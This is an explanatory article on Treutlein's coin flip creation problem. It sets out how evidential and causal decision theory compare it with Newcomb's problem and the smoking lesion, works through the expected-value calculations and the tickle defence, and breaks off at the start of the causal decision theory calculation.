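# Evidential decision theory and the coin flip creation problem

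## Stating the coin flip creation problem

The coin flip creation problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. Omega, a reliable and truthful being, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega creates an agent who will take only one of two boxes, and hides a million dollars in that box. If it lands tails, Omega creates an agent who will take both boxes, and puts the million in neither. The agent, who has not seen the coin, must then choose whether to take one box or both.

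Treutlein (2017) put the case forward in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the informal work on the subject. He worked at the time for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. He meant the case as a defence of evidential decision theory, which by his account most of the forum's writers thought was mistaken about problems of this kind. He built it from parts of two older problems, and much of the later argument is about which of the two it more closely resembles.

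### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older of the two problems in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

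In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts. Schwarz uses 95% in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and Isaacs and Levinstein require only high reliability in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). The exact figure matters little. The important facts are that the million is either in the opaque box or not before the agent chooses, and that people who one-box nearly always find it there. Two-boxers argue that because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, while one-boxers point out that they are the ones who leave rich. Schwarz notes that more than fifty years of debate have not produced a consensus.

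The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Brian Skyrms in 1980, has the same arithmetic as Newcomb's problem but a different story. In an imaginary world, smoking does no harm, yet smokers die of lung cancer far more often than other people because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $1,001,000 for smoking and escaping cancer, $1,000,000 for abstaining and escaping it, $1,000 for smoking and getting it, and nothing for abstaining and getting it.

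The story has a real precedent. According to Schwarz, tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to the evidence against cigarettes by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Philosophers call cases with this structure medical Newcomb problems. In each, a common cause, such as a gene, produces both a tempting act and a bad outcome that the act does not cause.

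In both problems, something the agent cannot affect has already determined whether she gets the million, and her choice affects only whether she gets another $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the problems differ in an important way. Newcomb's predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and uses it to predict her decision. A lesion influences her behaviour and separately causes tumours without modelling her, so the correlation between the behaviour and the tumours is a statistical by-product.

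### Four theories of choice

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. For each act, she considers how probable the various outcomes are given that she performs it, not whether the act would cause them. In Newcomb's problem she one-boxes, because one-boxing is strong evidence that she will get a million dollars. On the usual reading, she also declines to smoke in the lesion case, because smoking would be evidence that she has the arterial lesion.

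Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause, including the contents of the opaque box and the state of her arteries. So she two-boxes and smokes, and in each case she collects an extra $1,000.

Schwarz traces the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the word "independent". He imagines a student who draws up a decision table with "pass" and "fail" as the possible states, notices that skipping revision is more fun in either state, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Both sides agree that the states in such a table must be independent of the acts, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. Defenders of each theory accuse the other side of repeating the student's mistake.

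Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would be best, given that the same output appears wherever anyone runs or simulates that procedure, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has in effect run her procedure. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, since the lesion has not run it. Treutlein calls the family of such views "logical decision theories", which includes timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

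Updateless decision theory (UDT) also belongs to that family, and Treutlein discusses it at the greatest length. Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer, first described it in 2009. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the beliefs she held before she observed anything. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. Such an agent behaves as though she had made in advance every commitment she would have wished to make, and when she compares policies she counts everything in the world that depends on her decision procedure. UDT's recommendation is much less clear in the smoking lesion than in Newcomb's problem.

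### From a gene to a coin

Anyone who thinks it right to smoke therefore has a reason to reject EDT, and if they also think it right to one-box, they have a reason to prefer FDT to both older theories. In 2015 Caspar Oesterheld, also writing on LessWrong, asked whether the judgement about smoking might merely reflect how the problem is told. He kept the causal structure of the smoking lesion and moved it into Newcomb's setting.

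In Oesterheld's version, a study has found that most people who two-box in this sort of problem carry a certain gene, and that one-boxers do not. Omega looks at the agent's DNA instead of simulating her. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the gene is absent and leaves the box empty if the gene is present. The other box holds $1,000 as usual. The gene replaces the lesion, two-boxing replaces smoking, and the empty box replaces the cancer. Oesterheld presumed that most of his readers would one-box, and he asked what, if so, made this case different from the medical ones, in which many of the same people would side with CDT.

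An obvious place to look for a difference is the study that linked the gene to two-boxing. Treutlein reports an argument by Wei Dai about how such a link could arise. Suppose that all agents who follow UDT share some stretch of DNA, and that Omega learns which genes go with which behaviour by watching people choose. If UDT agents one-box, Omega will associate their DNA with one-boxing and fill the box for every one of them, whereas if they two-box, it will associate the same DNA with two-boxing. The gene would then be an indirect record of what UDT agents decide, and by reading it Omega would be doing something close to what Newcomb's predictor does. An agent could one-box for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, and the case would no longer be a medical one.

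This worry applies to medical cases in general. A common cause must affect the agent's choice somehow, and Treutlein observes that the usual descriptions don't specify whether it changes her decision theory, her preferences or her information. In the smoking lesion, the lesion most naturally changes her preferences. But then an agent who notices her own craving may already know whatever she could have learned from her smoking.

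Treutlein wanted a case without this doubt, so he replaced the gene with a coin and had Omega build the agent. Omega produces the correlation by creating each agent to match the toss, so no study is needed. The coin also doesn't record anyone's past decisions, because the toss comes first and affects the part of the agent that makes decisions.

### The case and its payoffs

Omega visits an agent and offers her the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. It then tells her that it created her. Omega flipped a coin on the day it did so.

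- If the coin came up heads, Omega made her such that she would one-box when she met this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box.
- If the coin came up tails, Omega made her such that she would two-box when she met this problem, and it put nothing in the opaque box.

Omega does not tell her how the coin fell. Should she take both boxes or only the opaque one?

The disposition that Omega builds in applies specifically to this problem, so an agent created after a tails toss might still one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Treutlein describes Omega as a flawless predictor, but Omega fills the box based on the coin toss rather than a prediction. In a second version, which he adds for comparison, Omega first simulates the agent's decision and fills the box accordingly. The coin is fair and is tossed once, in a single world with a single agent, who cares only about her own money.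 Treutlein labels the opaque box "A", while Yudkowsky and Soares label it "B".

In the causal graph of the case, one arrow runs from the coin to the agent, meaning her decision-making machinery, and another runs from the agent to her act. A third runs from the coin directly to the opaque box. No arrow runs from the agent or her act to the box. Her act and the box's contents are therefore correlated only because the coin influences both, and someone who already knew how the coin landed would learn nothing more about the box by watching her choose. The smoking lesion problem has the same causal structure, with the lesion in place of the coin.

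Two results of the toss and two acts make four combinations.

| Coin | Opaque box | Act | Agent receives | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1,000,000 | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Yes, in half of all creations |
| Heads | $1,000,000 | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | Never |
| Tails | Empty | One-boxing | $0 | Never |
| Tails | Empty | Two-boxing | $1,000 | Yes, in half of all creations |

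A causal decision theorist needs the two rows that never occur, because she compares acts while holding the contents of the box fixed. She compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 with $0 if it is empty. An evidential decision theorist compares only the rows that do occur. Much of the disagreement over the case is about whether the rows that never occur belong in the comparison.

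Now suppose that Omega goes through the whole procedure many times. Out of 1,000 creations about 500 follow a heads toss, and those agents receive $1,000,000 each. The other 500 or so receive $1,000 each. The average is

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500.

This sum can also be split by box. The opaque box contributes $500,000 on average, since it is full half the time and every agent takes it. The other box adds $1,000 for every agent who two-boxes. The average is therefore $500,000 plus $1,000 times the share of two-boxers, which Omega keeps at one half. Treutlein allows that the match between coin and act might be less than perfect, and the same formula covers that variant. If Omega errs once in a hundred creations, equally often after heads and after tails, the two missing rows occasionally occur, but half of the agents still two-box and the average is still $500,500.

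In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, a population of one-boxers averages $1,000,000 and a population of two-boxers averages $1,000, so persuading people to one-box would make them richer. In the coin flip case, persuasion could not change the average, because Omega goes on creating one-boxers and two-boxers in equal numbers.

### Three creation rules

Treutlein deliberately leaves open how Omega makes sure that the agent chooses as the coin dictates. He suggests that Omega may have written EDT or CDT into the agent's source code, or may have added a single hard-coded rule to an ordinary human brain. These mechanisms differ substantially, and the discussion under his post raised a further possibility, so we separate three creation rules.

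The crudest method is override, in which Omega adds an instruction that fixes the act whatever the agent's reasoning concludes. For example, the agent could have an ordinary human mind with one extra instruction that operates when she reaches for the boxes. After a tails toss, she may spend an hour convincing herself that one-boxing is right, but her hands will still close on both boxes.

A commenter on Treutlein's post told a similar story. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives one of each to each of three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT and logical decision theory respectively. All the pupils learn their lessons, but when they have to choose, one pupil of each guru does as the guru taught and the other inexplicably does the opposite. Each pair receives $1,001,000 in total, an average of $500,500 per pupil, whichever theory their guru taught.

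With selection by choice, nothing interferes with the agent's reasoning. Omega works out how each mind it could create would reason about the boxes, and creates one whose reasoning ends in the required act. Suppose it has two designs, one that would decide after reflection to take only the opaque box and one that would decide to take both. Omega builds the first after heads and the second after tails. In the comments, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov described the case in roughly these terms, saying that an agent whose decision does not fit the coin never reaches the boxes in that world, and Omega puts a different agent there instead. Under this rule Omega needs its powers of prediction again, since it has to know what a mind would decide before choosing whether to create it.

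The remaining rule is assignment by theory. Omega installs one decision theory on heads and another on tails, for instance EDT on heads and CDT on tails, and the agent then acts on that theory. This differs from selection by choice, which requires only that the agent make the right choice. After heads, an agent who one-boxes out of a superstition about transparent boxes would qualify under selection by choice, even though she follows no real decision theory. Assignment by theory also works only if the installed theory recommends the required act in this case, so anyone who describes the case this way has already assumed a view of what the theories recommend.

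The choice of rule affects nearly every later answer. Under override, the agent's act is evidence about the coin, but the conclusion of her reasoning is not. Under selection by choice, her conclusion and her act are the same for practical purposes, and both are evidence. Under assignment by theory, an agent who can tell which theory she follows can work out how the coin fell before she chooses, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. Many disagreements about the case are between people who have assumed different rules.

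The rules also differ on what it means to test a theory against the case. Demski (2026) argues in *Coherent Care* that a decision problem is something we put a decision procedure into to see how it performs, and that some procedures do not fit some problems. His example is CDT in the smoking lesion. An agent who knows she follows CDT expects to smoke and expects the same of anyone like her, so she cannot believe both that the published correlation is sound and that it applies to her.

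The same test gives different results for different versions of the coin flip case. Override accepts any procedure and then ignores its output. Selection by choice admits one-boxing procedures only after heads and two-boxing procedures only after tails. Under assignment by theory, the experimenter cannot choose a procedure to test, because Omega supplies it. A commenter on Treutlein's post made a similar objection years earlier, arguing that Omega cannot put a character called Bob through the case as described, because Bob always one-boxes. The objection is fair against selection by choice, where Omega could not create Bob after tails. It has less force against override, where Omega could create Bob after tails and then stop him from one-boxing.

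### The dispute over the case

Treutlein claims that EDT gets the case right and that causal and logical decision theories all get it wrong. An agent who one-boxes learns that the coin fell heads and collects the million, while an agent who two-boxes learns that it fell tails. Treutlein is unsure what UDT recommends and asks readers for their thoughts. He also concedes that an onlooker might think Omega is forcing the agent to act, and not see a decision at all.

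Treutlein's larger aim concerns the smoking lesion, which had long been a standard objection to EDT because so many people find it absurd to give up a harmless pleasure over a lesion that one either has or lacks. He expected some of those people to feel drawn to one-boxing in his case. If they did, and if the two cases have the same structure, they would have a reason to reconsider their view of the smoking lesion.

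But the shared structure can also be used to argue for two-boxing. Someone who is certain that smoking is right in the lesion case can accept everything Treutlein says about the resemblance and conclude that two-boxing is right in his case as well. The coin flip case then becomes another example of EDT's old fault, since the agent gives up $1,000 for good news about something she cannot affect. An early commenter made nearly the same argument, saying that if we may declare an answer correct and judge the theories by it, we could just as well declare two-boxing correct in medical problems and reject EDT. The same commenter asked whether patients should now choose their treatments by confounded correlations (correlations due to a common cause) rather than by what the treatments do.

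Treutlein's choice of a coin made this reversal easier. The gene in Oesterheld's version might have depended in some hidden way on the agent's reasoning, which would have given followers of FDT or UDT a reason to one-box. Treutlein used a coin to rule this out, so that only EDT would recommend one-boxing. The coin also made it obvious where the million comes from. The commenter with the three gurus concluded that the heads children owe their success to the toss and not to EDT, since the tails child who learned EDT did no better than any other tails child.

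On 30 March 2022, the LessWrong writer Heighn published a reply calling the case irrelevant in its title, on the ground that the coin, rather than any decision by the agent, determines the whole outcome. This objection is hard to reconcile with the commenters' objection that EDT gives the wrong answer. If the case poses no question that a decision theory could answer, EDT deserves no credit for one-boxing in it, but it also makes no mistake.

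## What evidential decision theory recommends

*Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed 2021) sums up EDT as advice to think about what one's decisions reveal instead of what they cause. In the coin flip case, the agent's decision reveals how the coin fell, so on the plainest reading EDT recommends one-boxing. On other readings, she already knows something about herself that tells her how the coin fell with certainty or near-certainty, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

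### The calculation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out EDT in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In *Decision*, a later chapter, he defines the desirability of an act as the utility the agent expects conditional on performing it. For the coin flip case this comes to

V(act) = P(heads | act) × U(heads and act) + P(tails | act) × U(tails and act).

P(heads | act) is the probability of heads given the act. U is the agent's utility, which can be measured in dollars because she cares only about her own money. Huttegger (2023) notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that in the decision theory economists normally use, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to her own acts. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent assigns probabilities to both, which is how an act can be evidence about a state.

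She gets the conditional probabilities by division. Before she decides, the combination of heads and one-boxing has probability ½, and so does the combination of tails and two-boxing. The other two combinations have probability 0. Each act therefore has probability ½ overall, and

P(heads | one-boxing) = ½ ÷ ½ = 1,

P(heads | two-boxing) = 0 ÷ ½ = 0.

Putting these into the formula gives

V(one-boxing) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000,

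V(two-boxing) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

One-boxing wins by $999,000. The tempting prize of $1,001,000 does appear in the sum, but with a weight of zero.

EDT uses the probability of heads given each act. The fair coin's ½ is the probability of heads before the agent takes her own act into account. Entering ½ in both lines is an easy mistake that replaces EDT's calculation with CDT's and yields $500,000 and $501,000.

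### How strong the correlation must be

Treutlein says that EDT still recommends one-boxing when the match between coin and act is imperfect, provided the correlation is high enough. The same formula shows how high. Let p be the probability of heads given one-boxing and q the probability of heads given two-boxing. Then

V(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000,

V(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

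One-boxing is better when p − q is greater than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. If Omega gets the match right with probability r after both heads and tails, then p = r and q = 1 − r. The condition becomes 2r − 1 > 0.001, so r has to exceed 50.05%. Huttegger calculates that in Newcomb's problem with 90% reliability, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The coin flip case has the same payoffs, so 90% reliability would give the same figures there.

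Omega's overall success rate can mislead when errors are more common after one coin result than the other, so it is safer to work out p and q separately. Suppose every heads agent one-boxes, but 99% of tails agents do too. The act then matches the coin in only 50.5% of creations. Everyone who two-boxes comes from a tails toss, so q is 0, while p is 0.5 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.503. One-boxing is worth about $503,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If the errors were symmetric, the same 50.5% would put one-boxing ahead by only $9,000.

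### The tickle defence

So far the agent has known nothing about herself that bears on the coin. But EDT uses her probabilities given everything she knows. People most often get its recommendation wrong by leaving out what she knows about herself.

In the standard illustration, a smoker notices her craving and so learns nothing more from lighting a cigarette, which means EDT permits smoking. This is the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in a 1982 book. The "tickle" is any inner sign of the common cause that the agent can observe before she acts. Once she has observed it, the sign "screens off" the cause from the act, meaning that the probability of the cause given the sign is the same whichever act she chooses.

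Jeffrey works through a numerical version based on the genetic hypothesis about smoking and cancer, which the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in 1959. Jeffrey supposes that 90% of people with the bad variant of the gene smoke and 20% get cancer, while 50% of everyone else smoke and 1% get cancer. He also supposes that a smoker starts out 30% confident that she has the bad variant. For her, the probability of cancer is 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits, and quitting is 1.8 units better on Jeffrey's scale of desirability. Her preference reverses if she then learns which variant she has, whichever it is. The probability of cancer is then the same whether she continues or quits, and continuing is better by 4.2 units if she has the bad variant and by 4.96 if she does not.

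A coin flip version needs an inner state to do the work of the craving. Suppose that Omega influences the agent only by giving her, or withholding, a faint pull towards the opaque box, too weak to change what the money is worth to her. It gives the pull to 99% of heads agents and to 1% of tails agents. An agent who notices the pull is 99% confident of heads, and she stays 99% confident whether she goes on to take one box or two. For her,

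V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

V(two-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

EDT now recommends two-boxing. An agent who looks for the pull and finds it missing reaches the same answer with smaller sums.

| What the agent knows | Heads, if she one-boxes | Heads, if she two-boxes | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega never errs; no inner sign | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
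| Omega is right 99% of the time; no inner sign | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Omega is right 50.05% of the time; no inner sign | 50.05% | 49.95% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| She has noticed the pull | 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| She has noticed that the pull is missing | 1% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Being 99% confident of heads produces this reversal only if the agent would stay that confident whichever act she chose. In the original case Omega never errs, so an agent who noticed some inner sign and became 99% confident of heads would still be certain of tails if she two-boxed. EDT would still recommend one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $1,000,000 against $1,000 for two-boxing. As long as the match is perfect and both acts remain possible, no inner sign can make her act uninformative. The tickle defence therefore needs either an imperfect match or an agent who can already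 tell exactly what she is going to do.

### Whether there is anything to notice

Ahmed endorses the tickle defence for medical cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (EDC, 2014). According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, this defence assumes that the agent believes the common cause works through her desires, and that she can tell by introspection what those desires are. Schwarz finds the second assumption more doubtful. He argues that decision theory requires an agent to choose what is best according to her actual beliefs and desires, and that she can do this consistently without knowing what they are.

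In the coin flip case the first assumption is at least as doubtful. Under selection by choice, heads agents and tails agents can love money equally, hold the same beliefs about the boxes, and differ only in the conclusion they reach, so there is no craving for an agent to notice. The first evidence she could observe of how the coin landed is her own conclusion, or her drift towards it. Treutlein holds that an agent should use her "evidential power" for as long as her act would still give her new information, and under selection by choice she has that power until she has made up her mind.

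Schwarz reports a further argument by Ahmed that does not require full self-knowledge. Ahmed supposes that EDT advises against smoking, and that the agent knows that smoking is the worse news and that, if she refrains, she will do so for that reason. When she refrains, she learns only that she is the sort of person who acts on good news. That has no bearing on whether she carries the gene, so smoking was not the worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

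The argument doesn't apply to selection by choice. An agent who one-boxes because it is good news also learns that she is someone who acts on good news. The coin must land heads for Omega to build someone who reasons her way to one-boxing, so what she learns about herself is strong evidence of heads, and one-boxing remains the better news.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay, makes a related point about a game in which each of two buttons reveals which gene the player carries. A player might hope that her reasoning screens off the gene from the button she presses. The essay replies that if the game links the button to the gene, it must also link the reasoning behind the press to the gene. It also describes an exception, a game in which carriers of the good gene mostly press button A without thinking, and the only people who reason their way to A carry the bad gene. Reasoning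 one's way to A is then bad news, and an EDT agent who knew this would press the other button unless it offered something even worse. An EDT agent must therefore consider the correlation among people who choose as she does, for reasons like hers.

Override raises a similar difficulty, because the hard-coded instruction links the coin to the act without involving the agent's reasoning. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (*Synthese*, 1987) distinguishes a predictor who forecasts a choice from one who makes her forecast come true by interfering with the choice. It treats cases of genetically influenced choice as equivalent to interference, and argues that causal and epistemic decision theories, properly qualified, do not diverge on them. If that is right, override does not separate EDT from CDT. EDT's formula still favours one-boxing when applied to the completed act, but the disagreement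 is over whether the agent chooses the completed act or only the attempt to perform it.

### An agent who knows which theory she follows

Under assignment by theory, an agent who recognises her own theory has the strongest possible inner sign of how the coin landed. Suppose she knows that Omega installs EDT after heads and CDT after tails, and finds that she follows EDT. If she would remain certain of heads even when two-boxing, she compares $1,000,000 for the opaque box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both.

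But Omega was supposed to have made her a one-boxer. The case as described is now inconsistent, because it requires EDT to lead her to one-box while she is told something that makes EDT recommend two-boxing. Even Omega can't make EDT recommend one-boxing in circumstances where it recommends two-boxing.

Omega could restore consistency in several ways. It could keep the agent from knowing which theory she follows, so that her act is informative again and she one-boxes as intended. It could install something cruder than EDT, such as a rule that always uses the correlation stated in the problem and ignores what the agent has since learned. Or, if self-aware EDT agents two-box, it could put them in the tails world and use another kind of agent for heads. An EDT agent then knows that the coin landed tails, compares $0 with $1,000, and two-boxes, as Omega intended.

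### Acts with probability zero

EDT has a further problem when the agent is certain how she will act. To find P(heads | two-boxing), she divides by the probability of two-boxing. If she is certain she will one-box, that probability is zero, so she has to divide zero by zero and V(two-boxing) is undefined. The calculation at the start of this section avoided this problem because two-boxing had probability ½, even though the combination of heads and two-boxing had probability zero.

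Ahmed suggests that deliberation will give an agent whatever information about her desire introspection has missed. When she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and so learns about her desire before she acts. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, the expected utility of not smoking is undefined, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

*Egan and Agents*, a paper proposing a modified EDT, observes that an agent must treat every option as a serious possibility to use the theory. One way to do this is to allow a small chance of a slip. This makes the division possible, but the answer then depends on what the agent thinks a slip would mean. Suppose the agent who knows that she follows EDT and that Omega installs EDT only after heads thinks she might two-box out of sheer clumsiness. Two-boxing then still leaves heads at 100% and is worth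 $1,001,000.

Now suppose instead that she is only 99% sure she has identified her theory correctly, and believes that EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box 99% of the time each. Two-boxing could then mean either a heads agent who slipped or a tails agent who had misread herself:

P(heads | two-boxing) = (0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

The same method gives a probability of about 0.9999 for heads given one-boxing. One-boxing is worth about $999,900 and two-boxing $501,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. This is consistent with her belief that EDT agents usually one-box. A one per cent doubt about her own theory reverses the recommendation, even though she began nearly certain of heads.

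Philosophers have also studied how an agent's estimates should change while she deliberates. Eells and Jeffrey thought that a sufficiently reflective agent always has a sign available in her current beliefs and desires, which Eells called a "metatickle". As she takes account of those beliefs and desires, the gap between p and q should shrink, and EDT should come to agree with CDT. Huttegger explains why Brian Skyrms found that the two theories can still disagree. Skyrms let the gap shrink to zero as the agent approached certainty about her act, and had her lean at each moment towards whichever act looked better.

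For example, let x be the agent's probability of two-boxing, and suppose that the gap is 4x(1 − x), which is widest when she is undecided. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, she leans towards one-boxing while the gap exceeds 0.001, so x falls until it reaches about 0.00025, or one in 4,000. She stops there because the two acts look equally good. She would settle on two-boxing only if she began almost certain of it.

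Huttegger builds other models in which evidential deliberation agrees with CDT more widely, though he still expects conflict where an agent doubts that she is fully effective. But for the created agent, the gap may never shrink. If she trusts Omega's description, two-boxing would mean tails however unlikely she thinks she is to two-box, so p and q stay at 1 and 0. Huttegger notes that when deliberation doesn't change such conditional probabilities, it almost always ends in one-boxing. As the created agent becomes surer that she will one-box, she also becomes surer of heads.

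### From the coin to the lesion

Treutlein bases the comparison with the smoking lesion on the causal graph that the two problems share. But EDT uses the agent's conditional probabilities, which can differ between problems with the same graph. An agent who feels the craving in the lesion case learns nothing from smoking, while an agent under selection by choice feels no pull and learns everything from her act. EDT can therefore recommend smoking in the first case and one-boxing in the second, so someone who does both is not being inconsistent.

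The comparison has force only if the agent cannot detect the lesion before she acts. Schwarz constructs such a case, "Smoking Lesion 2", in which the agent believes that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent does not know that she lacks the gene. She mildly prefers smoking but strongly prefers to avoid cancer. Carriers always smoke, so refraining would give her the excellent news that she does not carry the gene.

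Suppose that in the smoking lesion, 10% of people carry the gene and half of the others smoke. Then about 18% of smokers are carriers, and no abstainers are. Given the scenario's cancer rates, the probability of escaping cancer is about 81% for smokers and 99% for abstainers. With its payoffs, smoking is worth about $813,000 and abstaining $990,000, so EDT recommends that the agent give up a pleasure that can do her no harm. Schwarz regards this as plainly bad advice, though he is not fully convinced that the scenario is coherent.

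Smoking Lesion 2 is a better test of Treutlein's comparison than the usual smoking lesion problem. Someone who one-boxes in the coin flip case because the act is good news has the same reason not to smoke here. If she would smoke anyway, she needs to explain how the coin flip case differs. Treutlein guessed, in a reply to a commenter, that the smoking lesion would no longer count against EDT once it was specified unambiguously. Schwarz has supplied most of the missing detail, and EDT's answer still seems wrong to him.

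Other versions of the lesion story give no such test. In the LessWrong discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one contributor argues that the question is ill defined if the lesion damages the ability to reason, because the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies she is comparing.

Cases like these may seem too strange to matter. Schwarz reports that Ahmed rejects most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems and accepts only versions of the prisoners' dilemma. In these, two similar people each choose whether to cooperate, and one person's choice is evidence of the other's. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, an abstract for a philosophy talk, also holds that cases in which the theories recommend different choices are rare, and that one can often deal with them by redescribing the problem.

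Schwarz thinks a realistic Newcomb problem is easier to arrange than this. He imagines a subject who has swallowed a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. An experimenter offers her a visible $10 and an opaque box, with any money she takes going to her favourite charity, and says that she faced the same choice yesterday. The opaque box holds $1,000 if she one-boxed then and nothing otherwise. With these sums, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the gap between p and q exceeds 0.01, and Schwarz expects many people in her position to be more than 80% confident that the story is true. The case resembles Newcomb's problem more than it does the coin flip, because the same person's earlier decision determines what is in the box. He says EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any coherent scenario, however unlikely, so his objection to the theory doesn't depend on realism.

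### Choosing a medical treatment

A commenter raised a practical worry, accusing Treutlein of sending patients to their doctors with confounded correlations. Hospitals often give a drug mainly to people who are already very ill, so those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps everyone. If EDT recommends avoiding acts that correlate with bad outcomes, it will recommend that patients refuse a drug that would save some of them. The commenter asked for a demonstration that EDT gives patients good recommendations in cases without Omega.

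In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 severe cases and 1,000 mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 900 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. The death rate among severe patients is 40% with the drug and 50% without it, and among mild patients it is 5% with the drug and 10% without it. In total, 365 of the 1,000 people who took the drug die (36.5%), compared with 140 of the 1,000 who did not (14%). These totals make the drug look dangerous, although it lowers the death rate among both severe and mild patients.

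Under EDT, a patient who knows how ill she is should not use those totals, because they don't account for severity. Given that her case is severe, her risk is 40% with the drug and 50% without. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) calls a version of EDT "naive" if it uses correlations uncritically and "sophisticated" if, in effect, it holds confounders such as severity fixed. He treats the tickle defence as an example of the sophisticated approach.

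Suppose the patient hasn't seen her test results and doesn't know how ill she is. In the hospital's records, taking the drug was evidence of severe illness because doctors who had seen the test results prescribed it. This patient is deciding by thinking about the statistics, so unless something else connects her choice with her condition, her taking the drug is no evidence that her case is severe. If she thinks the two kinds of case are equally likely, her risk is 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it, and EDT recommends the drug. Treutlein makes the same reply about the smoking lesion, arguing that if the people in a study used a different decision theory or did not know the study's results, an EDT agent who conditions on everything she knows is not part of the group they belong to.

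The reply answers the objection in its simple form, but it relies on the patient knowing why the doctors prescribed as they did, and a causal decision theorist will say that this is causal knowledge. The reply also does not work when a hidden condition influences the patient's own choice, as the gene does in Smoking Lesion 2.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a remedy for that situation. In one of its examples, Coco loves chocolate, and her cravings for it are an early effect of an approaching migraine. Ordinary EDT seems to recommend that she go without chocolate, even though abstaining would not benefit her. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of behavior "managing the news". The paper suggests that an agent who knows her act is correlated with a fact it cannot affect should calculate with fictive probabilities that are the same for both acts. Coco then eats the chocolate. But if the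 probability of heads is the same for both acts, the created agent would also two-box, because two-boxing would have the higher expected value by $1,000. A defender of one-boxing therefore cannot adopt this remedy in every case.

Vassend argues that holding confounders fixed also has limits. In one example, someone with no technical skill owns a computer that usually works. She reasons that she should leave it alone, because doing so will not change its chance of working and any repair she attempts will lower that chance. Vassend claims that EDT cannot represent both of these premises. One reason is that her overall probability that the computer will work is an average of its probabilities given each thing she might do. If its probability of working given that she leaves it alone equals that average, its probabilities given each possible repair cannot all be lower, unless she assigns zero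 probability to attempting a repair. The example concerns how an agent can justify a choice without precise probabilities, and Vassend accepts that sophisticated EDT gives the right advice about the smoking gene.

The misleading correlation did not apply to the patient because her decision came about differently from the decisions in the records. Omega's rule, however, applies to the created agent by stipulation. Under selection by choice, it applies even if she devises an argument for being an exception, since Omega took her arguments into account when it chose which agent to create.

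## What causal decision theory recommends

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in the coin flip case, whatever the agent learns about the coin or herself. The calculation is simpler than EDT's, but it is problematic because it gives weight to outcomes Omega never allows, such as the agent leaving with both the million and the extra $1,000. Philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether a causal theory can exclude such outcomes.

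### The calculation

Write C(act) for the expected utility that CDT assigns to an act. In the coin flip case,

C(act) = P(heads // act) × U(heads and act) + P(tails // act) × U(tails and act).

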